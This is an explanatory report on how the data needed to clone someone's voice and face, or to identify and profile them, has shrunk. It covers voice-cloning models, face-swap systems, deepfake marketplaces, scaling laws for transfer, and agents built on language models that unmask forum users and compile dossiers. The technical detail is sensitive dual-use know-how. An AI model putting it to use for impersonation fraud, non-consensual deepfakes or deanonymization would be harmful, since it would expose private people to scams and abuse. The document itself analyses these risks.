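A year later, anyone could buy voice cloning. In January 2024, tens of thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a recorded call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary election. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that the man who made the audio received $150 for it. He used ElevenLabs, a commercial service that offered instant cloning from $5 a month. The political consultant behind the call was later fined $6 million.

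### Cloning on a phone

By 2026, the pools of training data had grown about a hundredfold. In January, Alibaba's Qwen team released open-weight models that clone a voice from three seconds of speech and start producing audio about a tenth of a second after receiving text. According to its *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), the team trained them on more than 5 million hours of speech in ten languages. The models can clone a voice from an embedding, as Baidu's did, or by continuing a recording, as VALL-E does. The second method better preserves the rhythm of the speech.

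In November, the American company Zyphra released the weights and training code for ZONOS3-Mini. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that has 886 million parameters, uses about 100 million of them at each step, and was trained on 6.1 million hours of speech. It generates speech in real time on a Pixel 9 phone or a MacBook Air, starting in less than a second. On a test in four languages, its clones scored 83.1 out of 100 for similarity, compared with 82.9 for the latest ElevenLabs model and 85.0 for the best commercial system tested.

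Cloning a voice from seconds of audio may not have required training on millions of hours of speech. *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (Guan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 100,000 hours. On a standard English test, it scored 0.738 for voice similarity, against 0.714 for a Qwen model trained on fifty times as much speech. The extra data may have added languages and improved reliability, but it didn't lead to closer imitation on this test. Enough speech data for voice cloning seems to have been available for some time, and recent gains probably come more from better methods.

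| Year and system | Pooled data | Data about the target | Model size or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, single-speaker models | None | About 20 hours | – |
| 2017, 108-speaker model | About 36 hours in total | About 20 minutes | – |
| 2018, Baidu's few-sample models | 820 hours, 2,484 speakers | 1 to 10 samples | About 25 million parameters |
| 2023, VALL-E | 60,000 hours, over 7,000 speakers | 3 seconds | 16 data-centre chips for training |
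| January 2026, Qwen3-TTS | Over 5 million hours | 3 seconds | 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters |
| November 2026, ZONOS3-Mini | 6.1 million hours | One short clip | 886 million parameters; runs on a phone or laptop |

The amount of recorded speech needed to clone a voice fell from 20 hours to three seconds, a factor of 24,000, but the clones in the table are not of equal quality. Baidu's clones from ten samples scored at most 3.16 out of 5 for naturalness, while real recordings scored 4.66. In 2018, a few samples were not enough to make a clone that could fool a relative. The data needed for a clone of a given quality fell later, and probably less steeply, than the data needed for a clone of any quality. Face cloning, covered in the next section, went through a similar decline.

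### A score higher than a real person's

Across the full 35-language test, ZONOS3-Mini's clones surprisingly scored higher for similarity to the real speaker (81.2) than two real recordings of the same person did (73.8).

The score comes from speaker-recognition software, which turns two recordings into embeddings and calculates how closely they point in the same direction. Two recordings of a real person score badly because people record on different days, in different moods and with different microphones. A clone is made from one sample and tends to stay close to it. An early version of ZONOS3-Mini scored 58 against the sample it had copied and only 52 against another recording of the same speaker.

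How the model receives the voice matters even more. It scored 81.2 when given an embedding, but when given the audio it scored 69.8, which is below the figure for real recordings. Zyphra's embeddings come from a network trained to tell speakers apart, which is also what the scoring software does, so the embedding probably passes on just the features the software measures. Clark and colleagues add that embeddings let them train briefly with the target recording as the reference, which raises the scores.

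The last stage of training also used the scoring software, rewarding the model partly for high similarity. This explains little of the model's margin over 73.8, because its score was already 79.8 before that stage.

The clones' advantage also disappears on everyday clips from the internet, where they scored 77.3 against 79.3 for real recordings. On clean readings, they scored 83.4 against 70.7. The headline figure shows that the clone matches its sample in the respects the software measures, but not that a parent would find the clone more like their daughter than her real voice.

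*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) tested how well such scores match what people hear. In the study, 1,290 listeners heard pairs of recordings and gave 124,876 judgments on whether the two voices belonged to the same person. The voices came from 100 American public figures, and a commercial system made the clones. Listeners attributed a clone and a real recording of its source to different people in 41% of responses, compared with 31% for two real recordings of one speaker made on different occasions.

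The clones trailed the real speakers by ten percentage points. Tang and Groh fitted the relation between software scores and listeners' answers on real speech, then applied it to synthetic speech. With all eleven models they tried, high scores overstated how often people would answer "same". A forecaster who followed only the software scores would conclude that cloned voices had already surpassed real ones.

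### What listeners can and cannot hear

Barrington and her co-authors ran the most direct test of whether people notice a cloned voice. They recorded 220 speakers and used ElevenLabs to clone each voice from the first two of the speaker's 32 recordings. Each of the 604 listeners did one of two tasks.

In the identity task, 304 people heard two clips and decided whether the same person was speaking. The researchers didn't tell them that some voices were artificial. The median listener answered "same" for 100% of the pairs spoken by one person and for 83% of the pairs in which one clip was a clone. For two different people with similar voices, the median was 11%, so the listeners were not answering "same" to everything. Real pairs may have been easier here than in *VIPBench* because each speaker made all their clips for the same project.

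In the naturalness task, the other 300 people heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or generated by AI. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, where guessing would give 50%.

In other studies, listeners were even worse at telling cloned voices from real ones. For *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), Lavan, Irvine and colleagues made clones from about four minutes of speech per person. Listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human. The team had removed breaths, clicks and background noise from all the recordings, which took away some clues. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, average accuracy was below chance. People relied on hesitations and emotion as signs of a human speaker, and current systems can imitate both.

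Brief practice does not seem to help people much in telling AI voices from human ones. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, gave 30 people about 12 minutes of clips labelled as human or AI. Afterwards, their brain activity differed between the two kinds of voice, but they were barely better at telling them apart.

These studies mostly tested listeners on voices they did not know, which is a serious gap for anyone interested in the telephone fraud. Barrington's speakers and listeners were strangers recruited through the same website, and the listeners in the brain study had never met the speakers. Even with the public figures in *VIPBench*, listeners failed to identify the first speaker in 78% of the trials. A parent, by contrast, has heard a daughter's voice for decades. Earlier research that Tang and Groh summarise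 finds that people match familiar voices much more accurately than unfamiliar ones because they can draw on long-term memory. The listener studies are therefore a better guide to whether a clone would fool a bank clerk than to whether it would fool the speaker's mother.

On the other hand, people in an experiment focus on the voice and often know that some clips are fake, while a frightened parent is thinking about the accident or arrest the caller describes. None of these studies shows which of the two effects is stronger.

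### What is still hard

Poor samples still make clones worse, but the problem is shrinking. On the same four languages, ZONOS3-Mini got 2.6% of words wrong when it cloned from clean readings and 5.0% when it cloned from everyday clips. Its similarity score fell from 83.1 to 77.5 with embeddings, and from 75.5 to 58.1 with raw audio. VALL-E had shown one reason sample quality matters, because it copied the room's echo and the speaker's emotion along with the voice. A calm sample recorded in a large hall would tend to produce a calm clone that sounds like it is in a large hall.

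Accents are harder to copy than the pitch or tone of a voice. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, cloned 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents, using three commercial systems and about 20 seconds of speech from each person. The 67 listeners found the clones of accented speakers less like the originals. They also found the clones in both groups easier to understand than the real recordings, especially for the accented speakers. The systems seem to shift unusual accents towards the standard one. Embedding distances, once adjusted for each speaker's normal variation, showed no difference between the two groups, so a software measure again failed to detect something that people notice.

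This is a weakness of pooled data in particular. A model fills in what the sample doesn't show with traits common among its training speakers, so it works best for people who resemble many of them. ZONOS3-Mini's developers tried to add accents with small extra sets of weights. The share of English clips that software recognised as having the intended accent rose from 13% to 39%, but the share of wrong words rose from 4% to 14%.

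AI voices also convey emotion less well than human ones. In Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *A barrier or a booster?*, Mandarin speakers recognised emotions more accurately and quickly in human voices. ZONOS3-Mini has controls for properties such as loudness, tempo and how positive the speaker sounds, but its developers found that some settings failed their checks for particular voices.

A cloning model supplies only the sound of a voice, so an impersonator still needs convincing words. In Barrington's study, the clones repeated what the real speakers had said, so even the unscripted clips had the right phrasing. Listeners still found unscripted speech easier to judge. In a small follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones, but the unscripted clips also tended to be longer, and the researchers could not separate the two effects. They suggest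 that someone who doubts a caller should keep the conversation going with open-ended questions.

A fraudster has to answer those questions without a transcript of the daughter's own words. Three seconds of audio show very little of how she jokes, complains or talks about her family, and recordings of thousands of strangers cannot supply it. Her messages or public videos may show some of it, but the fraudster would have to collect them, and few-shot cloning had otherwise made gathering more data about her unnecessary.

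## Face cloning: from thousands of frames to one photograph

A parent who doubts a voice on the telephone may ask for a video call, and then the fraudster also needs the daughter's face. The usual technique is face swapping, in which software replaces a performer's face in a video with the target's but keeps the performer's movements, expression and lighting. When such software first spread online in 2017, it needed thousands of pictures of the target, and users had to retrain it for each new person. By October 2026, it needed one photograph and no retraining.

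### Why early face swaps needed so many images

The early systems had one encoder and two decoders. The encoder, a network that compresses a picture of a face into a short description, was trained on pictures of both the performer and the target. Each decoder learned to rebuild one person's face from these descriptions. Because the two people shared an encoder, its descriptions captured things common to both faces, such as turning left or smiling. To make a swap, the user encoded a frame of the performer and passed the description to the target's decoder, which generated the target's face with the same pose and expression.

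The target's decoder was trained only on images of the target, so if the user had no pictures of the target looking up, the decoder had no basis for drawing the chin from below. Images of thousands of other people's chins would have helped, but the system had not been trained on them. *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this design required separate training for every pair of people.

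For Ars Technica's *I created my own deepfake* (December 2019), the journalist Timothy B. Lee put the face of a Star Trek character on a video of Mark Zuckerberg testifying before Congress. This took two weeks and cost $552. According to The Daily Dot, he started by collecting hours of footage, and the result was still imperfect.

### The Tom Cruise videos

In early 2021, three fake videos of the actor Tom Cruise drew more than 11 million views on TikTok. Kahn (2021) interviewed their creator, the Belgian visual effects artist Chris Ume, in *Deepfake master behind those viral Tom Cruise videos says the technology should*.

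Ume trained his software on 13,000 images of Cruise from almost every angle, then fine-tuned it on another 5,000 to 6,000. This took about two months. Each short clip then took two or three days to generate and another 24 hours to touch up, as Ume went through every frame correcting misaligned eyes and inconsistent hair. *Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes, and Disinformation* (Helmus, 2022) adds that the work required many hours of real footage and two professional graphics cards costing at least $5,795 each.

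Nine minutes of ordinary video, at 25 frames a second, contain more than 13,000 images. Ume still needed hours of footage because neighbouring frames are almost identical and the software required many different angles and expressions. A film star's career provides that variety, which a long recording of someone facing a webcam lacks.

Ume also needed Miles Fisher, an impersonator who looks like Cruise and can imitate his voice and mannerisms. Ume said the videos would have been impossible without him. In some moments, viewers saw Fisher's own face.

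The videos got past some detection software, although forensic analysts who examined them by hand still found signs of forgery. Ume told Kahn that ordinary consumers could not do what he had done, and that he could not have done it himself for someone who appeared in far less footage. This was true of his method, but researchers had already published a method that needed much less footage.

### Learning about faces in general

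*Few-Shot Adversarial Learning of Realistic Neural Talking Head Models* (Zakharov, Shysheya and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for animating a person's head from a handful of pictures. The most realistic earlier systems needed several minutes of video or a large set of photographs, and hours of training for each person. The team, at Samsung's AI Center in Moscow and the Skolkovo Institute, first trained its system on a large collection of videos of different speakers. Like Baidu's 2018 voice-cloning system, it used a separate network to produce an embedding and was then fine-tuned.

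Before training, existing software marks landmarks on every face, such as the outlines of the eyes and mouth, and turns them into a line drawing. The drawing records the pose and expression. Training then works as follows:

1. The embedder, a network with 15 million parameters, takes several frames of one person with their line drawings. It turns each frame into a list of 512 numbers, and the system averages the lists.
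2. The generator, with 38 million parameters, receives this average and the line drawing of a different frame from the same video. It tries to reproduce that frame.
3. A third network, the discriminator, scores how real the result looks and how well it fits the person and the pose. The generator learns to raise its score while the discriminator learns to tell real frames from generated ones.

In symbols, the embedding is

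ê = (1/K) Σ E(xₖ, yₖ),

where xₖ is a frame, yₖ is its line drawing, E is the embedder, and K is the number of frames, which was eight during training. Averaging helps to remove whatever is peculiar to one frame, such as a blink. The embedding then sets some of the generator's parameters, so it changes how the generator draws. Each round of training rehearses the eventual task, which is to draw somebody in a new pose after seeing only a few frames.

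For a new person, the system can compute an embedding and start generating immediately. The results looked realistic, but often not quite like the right person. Zakharov and colleagues call this the "identity gap" and could often close it by fine-tuning the generator on the same few frames. Fine-tuning took 44 seconds on one graphics card for a single frame and about four and a half minutes for 32 frames.

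Fine-tuning on a few frames worked only because the embedding had already supplied a good starting point for the person-specific parameters. When the team started those parameters from random values instead, it never got a plausible image.

To test the results, the researchers showed people three pictures of one person, two real and one fake, and asked them to find the fake. Someone guessing at random would be right 33% of the time. The larger pool in the table had about ten times as many videos as the smaller one.

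| Training pool and method | Fakes found, 1 frame of the target | 8 frames | 32 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller pool, with fine-tuning | 62% | 62% | 61% |
| Larger pool, embedding only | 43% | 40% | 38% |
| Larger pool, with fine-tuning | 46% | 39% | 33% |

With the smaller pool, 31 extra frames of the target made almost no difference. With the larger pool, a fake made from one frame was much harder to spot, and extra frames improved it further. With 32 frames, people could only guess. Baidu's researchers had seen the same pattern in voices, where extra recordings of the target helped little if the pool was too narrow. The comparison between pools is rough because the two collections also differed in resolution and frame rate.

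A perfect score in this test is less impressive because people saw small still images and the line drawings came from the target's own video. When the drawings came from someone else, as they would in an impersonation, the mismatch was noticeable because landmarks also capture the shape of the performer's face. The landmarks didn't record where the eyes were looking, either.

The system could also animate painted portraits. A painting shows its sitter from only one angle, so the generator had to produce the other angles from what it had learned about other people.

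### Swapping a face from one photograph

Later face-swapping systems dropped the fine-tuning. Typically, a face-recognition network turns a photograph of the target into an embedding, and a generator uses it to redraw the performer's face as the target's. Two methods published in October 2026 show how little time and computing power this now takes.

*Adversarial Latent Diffusion Distillation for One-Step Identity Swapping* (Shchekotov, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that swaps a face in a still image in 0.29 seconds on a data-centre chip. The best comparable earlier method took 5.8 seconds because it passed each image through the network 28 times instead of once. The training pool contained 4.1 million images of 540,000 people. The team started from a general image generator that could already draw faces, so the main stage of training took only about four and a half hours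 on four chips. In a test of 1,000 swaps by one version, face-recognition software picked the intended person first 96% of the time.

No real photograph shows one person with another's face, so collecting more photographs could not provide the examples needed to train a face-swapping model. Both October teams made these examples with an earlier model. They used it to put a different person's face on a real photograph, then trained the new model to restore the original face, with the unaltered photograph as the correct answer.

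Luo and colleagues apply face swapping to live video. Their method redraws only the area around the face and uses only a few earlier frames, because the performer's video already provides the background and the movement. It runs at about 21 frames a second on one consumer graphics card, with a delay of 1.8 seconds, and stays stable for up to ten minutes. On the same card, a method from January 2026 ran at fewer than two frames a second, with a delay of 45 seconds.

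Live face swapping was already possible. An older method that processes each frame separately has a delay of a twentieth of a second and scores higher for resemblance, but Luo and colleagues found its results less realistic and less faithful to the performer's lighting and expressions. Their method produces better quality at nearly live speed, though its delay of almost two seconds would still be awkward in conversation.

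Software scores are as unreliable for faces as for voices. Shchekotov and colleagues found that one earlier system scored 0.64 for resemblance when measured with the face-recognition network used in its training, but 0.39 with an independent network. They also report that face swapping still works less well for unusual faces and for people of very different ages. The weakness with unusual faces resembles the trouble voice models have with strong accents, probably because in both cases the training pool contains few similar people.

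### What the prices reveal

If images of the target were the bottleneck, people buying face swaps should have paid for them. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from late 2023 on the largest open community trading in sexual deepfakes, almost all made without the consent of the people depicted. Only 58 posts named a price. The average was $87.50 per video, and prices ranged from $1 to $1,500.

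The availability of images of the target was one of the main factors in the price, along with quality, difficult camera angles and speed. Experienced members recommended collecting 3,000 to 15,000 images of each person. Buyers who brought their own images could apparently pay less.

Members gave away existing collections of images, and only two of 711 discussions about sharing them involved payment. Collections of new people took hours of work to assemble and were much harder to get. Of 326 requests for one, about 40% received any reply and 8% received a link to files. One member offered to pay some or all of a collector's rent in return for three or four good collections a month.

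The highest price was $1,500, which a moderator suggested for a scene that was too complicated for AI and would take a professional effects artist at least two weeks, so the buyer would have been paying for skill. The evidence on prices is limited because most negotiations were private, and Han and colleagues could not tell whether prices had risen or fallen.

By the end of 2024, cloning a face in still images required much less data. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable variants of open-weight image generators adapted to depict particular people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of roughly 2,000 variants examined more closely, 96% depicted women.

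Many creators reported using as few as 20 images, and one tutorial advertised fine-tuning in 15 minutes on a consumer machine. Hawkins and colleagues took these figures from creators' descriptions and online guides and, for ethical reasons, did not test the models. Some of the most popular variants used about 200 images. Once a creator had posted a variant, other people could use it without any pictures of the person. The creators received about $1,500 in tips altogether, or roughly four cents per variant.

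The fall from thousands of images to 20 partly reflects the difference between video and still pictures, so it overstates the progress in either. But the data barrier was already falling in 2023, first for people who would accept lower quality. Some members of the marketplace made quick, cheap videos of simple scenes with software that needed very few images, while buyers who wanted difficult scenes still paid experts who had large image collections.

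### The end of protection through obscurity

When a face swap needed thousands of varied images, most people were safe because no such collection of them existed. Fame was only a rough guide to who had enough footage to be at risk. Han and colleagues found more than 300 deepfake videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters who had little or no social media following, but whose work had presumably left plenty of footage of them looking into a camera.

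The targets already included people who were not celebrities. Of the 1,942 people most often depicted on the site, 14% fell far below its own minimum for fame, and the researchers could find no online presence for 29 of them. One buyer, who had asked for a video of someone described as a partner, reported receiving it within a week after sending only a few photographs. The subjects in Hawkins and colleagues' study included an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers.

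Ume's figures help explain why private people had the most to lose. He spent about two months training the software on Cruise, which he had to do only once, and then up to four days on each clip. At that pace, someone making 30 clips of a film star would spend six days per clip, including two days for each clip's share of the training. A single clip of a private person would take 64 days. Without the training, either clip would take four days, so the time that protects the film star falls by a third and the time that protects the private person falls by more than nine tenths.

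Low-quality deepfakes can also harm people. Han and colleagues cite earlier research finding that viewers of sexual deepfakes often know they are fake, and that the emotional and reputational damage to the person depicted does not depend on realism. Poor face swaps made from a few photographs were therefore enough for this kind of abuse years before they could have deceived anyone. The telephone fraud requires a more convincing fake because the parent has to believe what they see.

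In the lab, face cloning was only about a year behind voice cloning. Baidu cloned voices from a few samples in 2018, and Zakharov and colleagues animated faces from one frame in 2019. Convincing results took longer. VALL-E arrived in 2023, when makers of high-quality face swaps were still collecting thousands of images. Video is probably slower to master because a face has to stay consistent as it turns, speaks and passes behind a hand.

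### Acting, editing and live conversation

A face swap still needs a performer, however little data it needs about the target. Even Luo and colleagues' method depends on a performer for its efficiency, since it takes all the movement from the performer's video.

By 2023, other systems no longer needed a performer. For Axios' *How to create your own personal deepfake* (2023), a reporter sent a company a two-minute video of himself and got back a double that could speak almost anything he typed, though it could only talk. The Iowa Source's *It's Easier Than Ever to Make Your Own Deepfakes with Sora 2* describes a later app that could put its user in any scene, such as galloping on a horse or hitting a tennis serve. The user only had to read three numbers aloud and look left and right. The app replaced the acting, filming and editing that had taken Fisher and Ume days.

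Both services asked for a recording of the person, even though other systems could already work from a photograph. People can easily record themselves reading out numbers that have just appeared on a screen, which is hard to fake with only their pictures. The recording may therefore have been as much a check on consent as a technical need.

Live conversation is where scammers have needed people the longest. Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal in deepfake video* (2026), which relays a WIRED investigation, describes job advertisements from criminal compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos. The "AI models" they recruit are people who appear on about a hundred live video calls a day to win over victims of romance and cryptocurrency scams.

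It is unclear from the advertisements why the compounds still recruit people for this. Fully artificial callers may not yet be convincing enough, or a person may be better at charming a stranger and noticing when they become suspicious. In 2026, a fraudster would need only one photograph of the daughter to impersonate her on a video call, but would probably still put a person in front of the camera.

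## Which data about a target scale can replace and which it cannot

Cloning a voice or a face takes little data about the target because people's voices and faces have much in common. A model trained on other people needs the target's data only to learn how the target differs from them. Other people's data doesn't help when the missing fact is unrelated to them. If a bank assigns a customer a random PIN, a model trained on every other customer's PIN would learn nothing about hers.

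### Measuring what remains unknown

Information theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with uncertainty and communication, gives this limit an exact form. Let X be what the attacker needs to know, and let Y be everything they already have, including a model's pooled data and any samples of the target. The conditional entropy of X given Y is

H(X | Y) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(x | y),

where p(x, y) is the probability that X is x and Y is y, p(x | y) is the probability of x for someone who knows y, and the sum runs over all combinations. The result is in bits. It is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions that someone who knows Y would still have to ask to find out X.

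If Y determines X, the conditional entropy H(X | Y) is zero. If the two are independent, it equals H(X), the uncertainty about X before seeing Y, and Y doesn't help predict X. In between, Y provides H(X) − H(X | Y) bits of information about X, which a model can fill in.

A model's average prediction error, measured in bits, is

error = H(X | Y) + D,

where D is never negative and measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct ones. Bigger models and longer training reduce D. More pooled data can also reduce H(X | Y), but only if the new data have some connection with X that the old data lacked.

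### A voice, a key and a payment procedure

Most of what a listener would notice about a voice can be predicted from the speaker's language and accent and from how human throats work. A few seconds of the person's speech supply most of the rest. The attacker doesn't need an exact copy either, since a clone that differs slightly from a daughter's voice will pass if her parent can't hear the difference.

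A random 256-bit key, of the kind that protects encrypted files, has no pattern. Its entropy is 256 bits, even for someone who has seen a billion other keys. Guessing it would take about 6 × 10⁷⁶ attempts on average, or around 10⁴⁵ years at a trillion trillion attempts a second. A key that is almost right doesn't open the file. Passwords that people make up are much weaker, because people like names, dates and familiar words.

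Entropy measures missing information, but some keys are protected by the difficulty of a computation instead. In many systems, a private key is determined by a public key that anyone can look up. The private key's conditional entropy given the public key is then zero, and its secrecy depends entirely on how much computation it takes to work backwards. A better algorithm could remove that protection. According to 爱范儿's Chinese news report *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a rumour that AI had broken Bitcoin's cryptography briefly cut the currency's price by nearly 14% in early December 2026, though no public evidence supported the rumour.

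Scale can replace some of the data an attacker needs about a company's unpublished payment procedure, less than for a voice but more than for a random key. Companies follow similar accounting practices, so a model that has learned from manuals and job advertisements can guess much of the procedure. Suppose a fraudster needs three facts: the sum above which a second person must approve a payment, who that person is, and the six-digit number that the company's software randomly assigned to a supplier. Someone with no knowledge of business might consider any of 1,000 sums and any of 200 employees equally likely. A good model might assign probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 to four sums, and the same probabilities to four employees.

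| What the fraudster needs | Uncertainty without general knowledge | Uncertainty with it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval threshold | 10.0 bits | 1.75 bits |
| Who approves | 7.6 bits | 1.75 bits |
| Supplier number | 19.9 bits | 19.9 bits |
| Total | 37.5 bits | 23.4 bits |

General knowledge removes 14 bits of uncertainty. But even a model that always got the threshold and the approver right would improve the fraudster's chance of guessing all three facts only from one in four million to one in a million. The supplier number would still have to come from the company or the supplier.

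### How much data pre-training saves

OpenAI researchers measured how far one kind of data can replace another in 2021, when few-shot cloning was still crude. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained language models of many sizes to predict code in the programming language Python. Some models learned only from Python, while others learned from ordinary text first and then received fine-tuning on Python. For each fine-tuned model, the team worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well without the text. This amount, the effective data transferred, followed the law

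D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β,

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is roughly the number of parameters in the model. The fitted constants were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a model with 100 million parameters and a million characters of Python, the law gives

D_T = 19,000 × 12 × 1,100 ≈ 250 million characters.

Learning from text first was worth 250 times as much Python as the model received. A model ten times larger would get 2.4 times as much benefit, equivalent to about 600 million characters of Python. Matching that increase by adding Python instead would take roughly a hundred times more of it. So when data about the target are scarce, a larger model can make up for a great deal of what is missing.

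The content of the pre-training data matters as well as scale. When half of that data was code in other programming languages, the estimated benefit of pre-training for a very large model with almost no Python data rose about tenfold.

Hernandez and colleagues tested only one target, Python, and their law failed once Python was plentiful. Small models with plenty of Python did worse if they had first been trained on text. The law also measures the benefit of training on text in characters of other people's Python, which limits what we can infer from it about secrets. No amount of other people's code would help a model predict a random password that a programmer left in a file.

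Later work confirms that pre-training saves data, but the effect of model size varies. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) fits the same kind of law to models that read electrocardiograms. Fine-tuning reduced the data needed on all six tasks, but the exponent for model size was negative on each, so smaller models saved relatively more data. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) finds that transfer among six kinds of scan is uneven and often mainly one-way, with some kinds gaining little from the others' data. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) offers some theory for the basic effect.

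### The gap and the floor

The most useful extension for this question separates two reasons why pooled data can fail. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fine-tuned a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on five collections of data, using copies saved at different stages of its pre-training. He fitted the results of 750 training runs to

L = (A p^(−α) + G) f^(−β) + E,

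where L is the prediction error, p the amount of pre-training, f the amount of fine-tuning data, and A, α and β are constants. G is the transfer gap, which remains however long the pre-training lasts. Only data from the target can shrink its effect. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited data of both kinds, and it is an estimate of the entropy of the material itself.

| Fine-tuning data | Transfer gap, G | Irreducible error, E |
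|---|---|---|
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 1.76 |
| Genome of a house cat | 0.55 | 2.68 |
| Emails from the company Enron | 0.60 | 1.37 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 1.37 |
| Biographies from an invented world | 2.57 | 0.54 |

The invented biographies have the largest gap and the lowest floor. They follow regular patterns that differ from those in the pre-training data, so a modest sample is very informative. According to the fitted equation, even with unlimited pre-training, going from 10 to 1,000 fine-tuning examples would cut the error by 0.84 for the biographies and by only 0.03 for the mathematics papers. By the end, more pre-training on the same data could have cut the error on the biographies by only about 0.05.

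A company with its own forms and jargon resembles the invented world. An attacker with a few of its internal documents could learn a lot from them, and no amount of general reading would fully replace them. The cat genome is closer to the random key, since the model found little in it to learn from any source. The Enron emails probably make company correspondence look easier to learn than it is, because they were already in the pre-training data.

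These figures come from one fairly small model, and Barnett warns against extending them to much larger ones. The gap also depends on the pool of pre-training data. *LLM-Inspired Pretrain-Then-Finetune for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (2026) likewise treats the distance between pool and target as fixed for a given pool, so a more suitable pool could reduce it. A forecaster who sees a large gap today should ask whether anyone is likely to collect data closer to the target.

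### Data the target has already given away

Better models also weaken the data barrier by finding and combining what people have already published about themselves. Here the attacker adds facts about the target to Y instead of guessing X from general patterns. Singling out one person among eight billion takes only 33 bits of information, and ordinary details quickly add up to that. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an old finding that zip code, birth date and sex together identify 87% of Americans.

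In 2023, Staab and colleagues studied how language models infer personal attributes from text. For example, a remark about a tram line can reveal the writer's city. Lermen and colleagues conclude from that work that the models use the same clues as a skilled investigator and mainly change the cost of the investigation.

In their own experiments, they go on to identify the author by name. In one, they took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 correctly, or 67%, and got 25 wrong. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

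A larger test matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A model summarised what each person had revealed, a search on embeddings produced a shortlist of 100, and stronger models picked the best candidate and checked it. The system gave an answer only if its confidence score passed a threshold. With the threshold set so that 99% of answers were right, the system found 45% of the accounts. Search alone found 4%, and an older method without language models found 0.1%.

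A larger pool of candidates protects each person surprisingly little. At 90% precision, meaning one answer in ten was wrong, Lermen and colleagues identified 68% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000, and they project about 27% among 100 million. How much a person has written matters more. When the team tried to link people's posts about films across Reddit communities, it identified 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

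People who link their forum account to their real name are probably easier to find than people who are trying to hide, so the share found is likely to be lower in practice. The researchers expect the rate of wrong answers to change less.

### Recognising an author without searching

By November 2026, a model could often name a text's author without searching. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without supplying candidates, writing samples or web access. The strongest evidence comes from 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to a 2020 machine-learning conference. The text and authorship of these reviews had never been public, yet Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them.

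The model was almost certainly trained on other writing by the same people, so this is probably not an exception to the rule that scale cannot supply facts about an individual. For anyone who publishes a lot, the training data already includes data about that person. Fable 5.2 named none of the reviewers it rated as completely unfamiliar and 76% of those it rated as most familiar. On Reddit, it recognised 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in that community over the past year, and 2% of comments by people with no earlier activity there.

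The researchers also varied how much the model reasoned before answering, which is nearly a direct test of whether computing power can replace missing data.

| Fable 5.2's familiarity with the Reddit account | Correct with low reasoning effort | Correct with maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Very familiar | 88% | 89% |
| Moderately familiar | 70% | 85% |
| A little familiar | 8% | 38% |
| Unfamiliar | 0% | 8% |

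Extra reasoning helped most when the model had seen a little of a person's writing, and didn't help much when it had seen almost none. The 8% in the bottom row may come from clues in the comments themselves, or from accounts the model had seen more of than its rating suggests.

Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it gave a confidence of at least 25%, and only 0.3% of all its answers were wrong with a stated confidence of at least 80%. Rewriting a text with AI to disguise its style gave partial protection, cutting the success rate of two other models from about 41% to 15% on one set of private reviews.

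Recognising a person also helps a model imitate their wording, which a voice clone does not supply. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write comments in the style of particular Reddit users, given only the username and the community. The same model then tried to identify the user from each imitation. It identified at least one imitation for 45% of the users whom it both rated as familiar and could recognise from real comments, and for none of the 149 users who met neither condition. A human reader might judge the imitations differently, but a daughter who posts rarely still seems hard to imitate without her messages.

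### Dossiers for $16

The average person's best protection against investigation has been that nobody would pay for it. For *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes a dossier on a person from public online sources. It matched professional investigators on intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' families, relationships and whereabouts, at an eighteenth of the cost. 爱范儿 reports that an investigation cost $16 with the agent and almost $300 with professionals. At those prices, $30,000 would buy about 100 investigations from professionals or nearly 1,900 from the agent.

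The team made longer dossiers on about 140 people for roughly $100 each, and 89 of them read and rated their own. According to 爱范儿, they rated the accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, and 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or someone close to them. They estimated that a person would have needed a median of 30 hours to compile a dossier.

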